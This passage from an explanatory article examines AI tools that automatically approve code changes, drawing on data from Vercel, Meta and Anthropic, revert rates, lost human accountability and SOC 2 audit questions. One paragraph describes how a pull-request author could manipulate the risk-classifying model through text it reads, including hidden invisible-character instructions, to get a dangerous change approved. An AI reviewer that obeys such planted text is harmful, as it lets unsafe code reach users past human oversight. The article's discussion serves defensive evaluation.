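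Meta does use a separate standard. Adams and colleagues describe a model that predicts how likely each change is to cause trouble. By default, a change written by a person qualifies for automatic review only if its predicted risk is in the lowest 5%. For some AI-driven maintenance tasks with good records, the cutoff can be as high as 50%. A language model must then place everything in these AI-written changes in a safe category, such as formatting or removing unused code, and rate its confidence at 8 out of 10 or higher. Any sign of risk rules out automatic acceptance.

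### Evidence from Vercel and Meta

Many human approvals involve little reading. *58% of PRs in our largest monorepo merge without human review*, from the web-hosting company Vercel, describes a project with more than 400 pull requests a week. People had approved over half of them without a comment, and 18% in under five minutes. Some of those changes no doubt needed only a glance, but requiring approval for them achieved little.

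Vercel had Google's Gemini label each pull request as high or low risk. The company first recorded the labels without acting on them, then showed them to engineers, and finally let an agent approve the low-risk changes. The average wait before merging fell from 29 hours to 10.9.

None of the 671 low-risk pull requests that skipped review were later reverted (undone), compared with 2 of the 513 that people still reviewed. That difference could easily be chance. Vercel also did not assign changes to the two groups at random, and people may have chosen to review the ones that worried them. Vercel calculated that zero reverts out of 671 is compatible with a true revert rate of up to 0.6%. The result is good evidence that skipping review did not cause many obvious failures in this project.

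Reviewers also seem to have used the time they saved on riskier changes. Their load fell from 13 pull requests a week to about five, and the wait for a first review of large, high-risk changes fell from 24.7 hours to 9. The share of high-risk reviews that raised a security concern rose from 6.3% to 27.2%. This supports the main argument for automatic approval, that people can give dangerous changes more attention if they don't have to sign off on trivial ones. But the share of high-risk changes that people approved with little or no scrutiny barely moved, from 12.4% to 11.9%. In the one rollback that involved an incident, the classifier had correctly labelled a change to the site's redirects as high-risk, and a person had approved it.

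The classifier makes mistakes too. It labelled 92% of security-related pull requests as high-risk and the other 8% or so as low-risk. Vercel limits the damage by always requiring a human reviewer for files with designated owners and for changes to 100 or more files.

An attacker could also try to cause such a mistake, since the classifier reads text written by the pull request's author. Vercel strips invisible characters that could hide instructions and never automatically approves changes from authors it doesn't trust. It describes the worst case as one low-risk pull request slipping through, but a competent attacker would try to get a dangerous change labelled as low-risk, which would be worse.

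Meta's results cover far more changes but are harder to interpret. Changes that went through automatic review were reverted a third as often as other changes and caused production incidents a fiftieth as often. But Meta selected them because it expected them to be safe, and it excluded any AI maintenance task that had caused an incident in the previous 60 days. They would probably have done much better than other changes no matter who reviewed them, so the comparison doesn't show how many bugs a human reviewer would have caught.

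### Anthropic's revert figures

Claude writes about 90% of the code for the Anthropic team that builds Claude Code, the company's coding agent. A classifier decides whether each change needs approval from two people, one or none. *How the Claude Code team does code review* (Wang, Osmani and Lunt, 2026) reports that merged pull requests more than doubled from June to September, while the share that the team had to revert fell by more than 40%.

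The number of reverts can rise even when the share of changes reverted falls. If the number of merged pull requests had exactly doubled and the share reverted had fallen by exactly 40%, the team would have reverted 20% more changes in September than in June.

Reverts are also a weak measure of the bugs that reviewers miss. Somebody has to notice a problem, trace it to a particular change and decide to undo that change, so an undiscovered security hole doesn't lead to a revert. The Claude Code team can also deal with a problem without reverting the change. It releases features behind flags, which let it turn a feature off without removing the code, and it can "fix forward" by merging a correction. Anthropic published the figures in mid-October, so the September changes had had less time to go wrong, unless the team counted reverts within a fixed period after each merge.

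These weaknesses matter because the team uses its revert and incident rates to decide how much human review it can do without. It wants most pull requests to merge with at most one person involved, who can be the author, as long as neither rate rises. If bugs take a year to surface, the team could cut human review too far before either rate rises.

The figures suggest that the team's whole process handled much more code without an obvious rise in failures. The figures predate the release of Claude Approvals, and Anthropic calls Claude's review only one layer of a process that also includes tests and gradual releases. They cannot show how well Claude's approvals would work for a customer without those other layers.

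### The missing second person

Companies that use automatic approval usually hold the author responsible. At Intercom, the engineer who ships a change has to watch it go live and be ready to undo it, whether a person or an AI approved it. Any engineer can still ask for a human review.

Requiring human approval makes a second person answerable for a change, along with its author. Letting an AI tool approve the change removes that second person. The loss is greatest when a coding agent wrote the change, because the developer who submitted it may not have read it closely either.

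Wang and colleagues argue that whether a person read the code is an imprecise measure of what could go wrong and which check would catch it. That is reasonable for bugs. They acknowledge that review also builds a shared understanding of the code, but their article is mostly about catching bugs. InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) highlights the team's claim that nobody keeps a complete mental model of the code base, though few people could do that for any large program. It would be more serious if no one on the team understood some part of the program, and an approval policy based only on risk could let that happen through many individually harmless changes.

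Claude Ship lets one company's agents do nearly all the work on a code change. A developer can have Claude write the code and then type `/ship`. Claude then opens the pull request, reviews it, and deals with the feedback and failing tests. It also approves the pull request if the policy allows. If the agents share a misunderstanding, it can go unnoticed at every step.

In *Claude Reviewing Claude*, the programmer paddo (2026) had models from other companies review changes that Claude had already reviewed. In 29 of 51 reviews, these models reported at least one serious bug that Claude then confirmed. One bug let a user read another user's files. But the serious bugs came from only about ten changes, and some of the code had changed between the two reviews, so paddo calls the result a signal and not a benchmark. Even so, letting Claude approve changes after its own review could have allowed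 some of those bugs to be merged.

Anthropic's own team follows stricter review rules than its product requires of customers. According to paddo, a person must always approve changes to Anthropic's billing code, automatic updater and test configuration, and an agent's approval never counts as a person's. A customer whose GitHub rules require one approval can let Claude provide it.

### What auditors accept

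Many software companies need an outside auditor to confirm that they control changes to their systems, often under SOC 2, a standard for firms that handle customers' data. Vercel argues that such frameworks require companies to authorise, document, test and approve changes through a consistent process, but do not specifically require a person to review them. It says that it kept its SOC 2 compliance throughout the trial and that its head of governance, risk and compliance helped design the system.

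Vercel also considers its records better now. When every change needed human approval, 52% of approvals came with no explanation, whereas the classifier records its reasons for each one. An auditor can check those reasons against the code, but they are still a model's account of its own decision.

In *AI-Only Code Reviews and SOC 2 Change Management*, a thread on a forum run by the compliance company Vanta, someone considering AI-only review asked whether anyone had passed an audit that way and what evidence the auditor had wanted. They also asked how to stop Vanta's automated tests from flagging every merge reviewed only by AI as a failure.

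Meta does not let its system approve engineers' changes to code that falls under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a US law on corporate financial reporting, because it believes such areas need human judgement.

A company's own controls may be stricter than the standard. SOC 2 auditors test the controls a company has described, so a company that told its auditor a second engineer approves every change would violate its own control if Claude or Copilot approved one alone. It would need to revise that description, and get the auditor's agreement, before turning on automatic approval.
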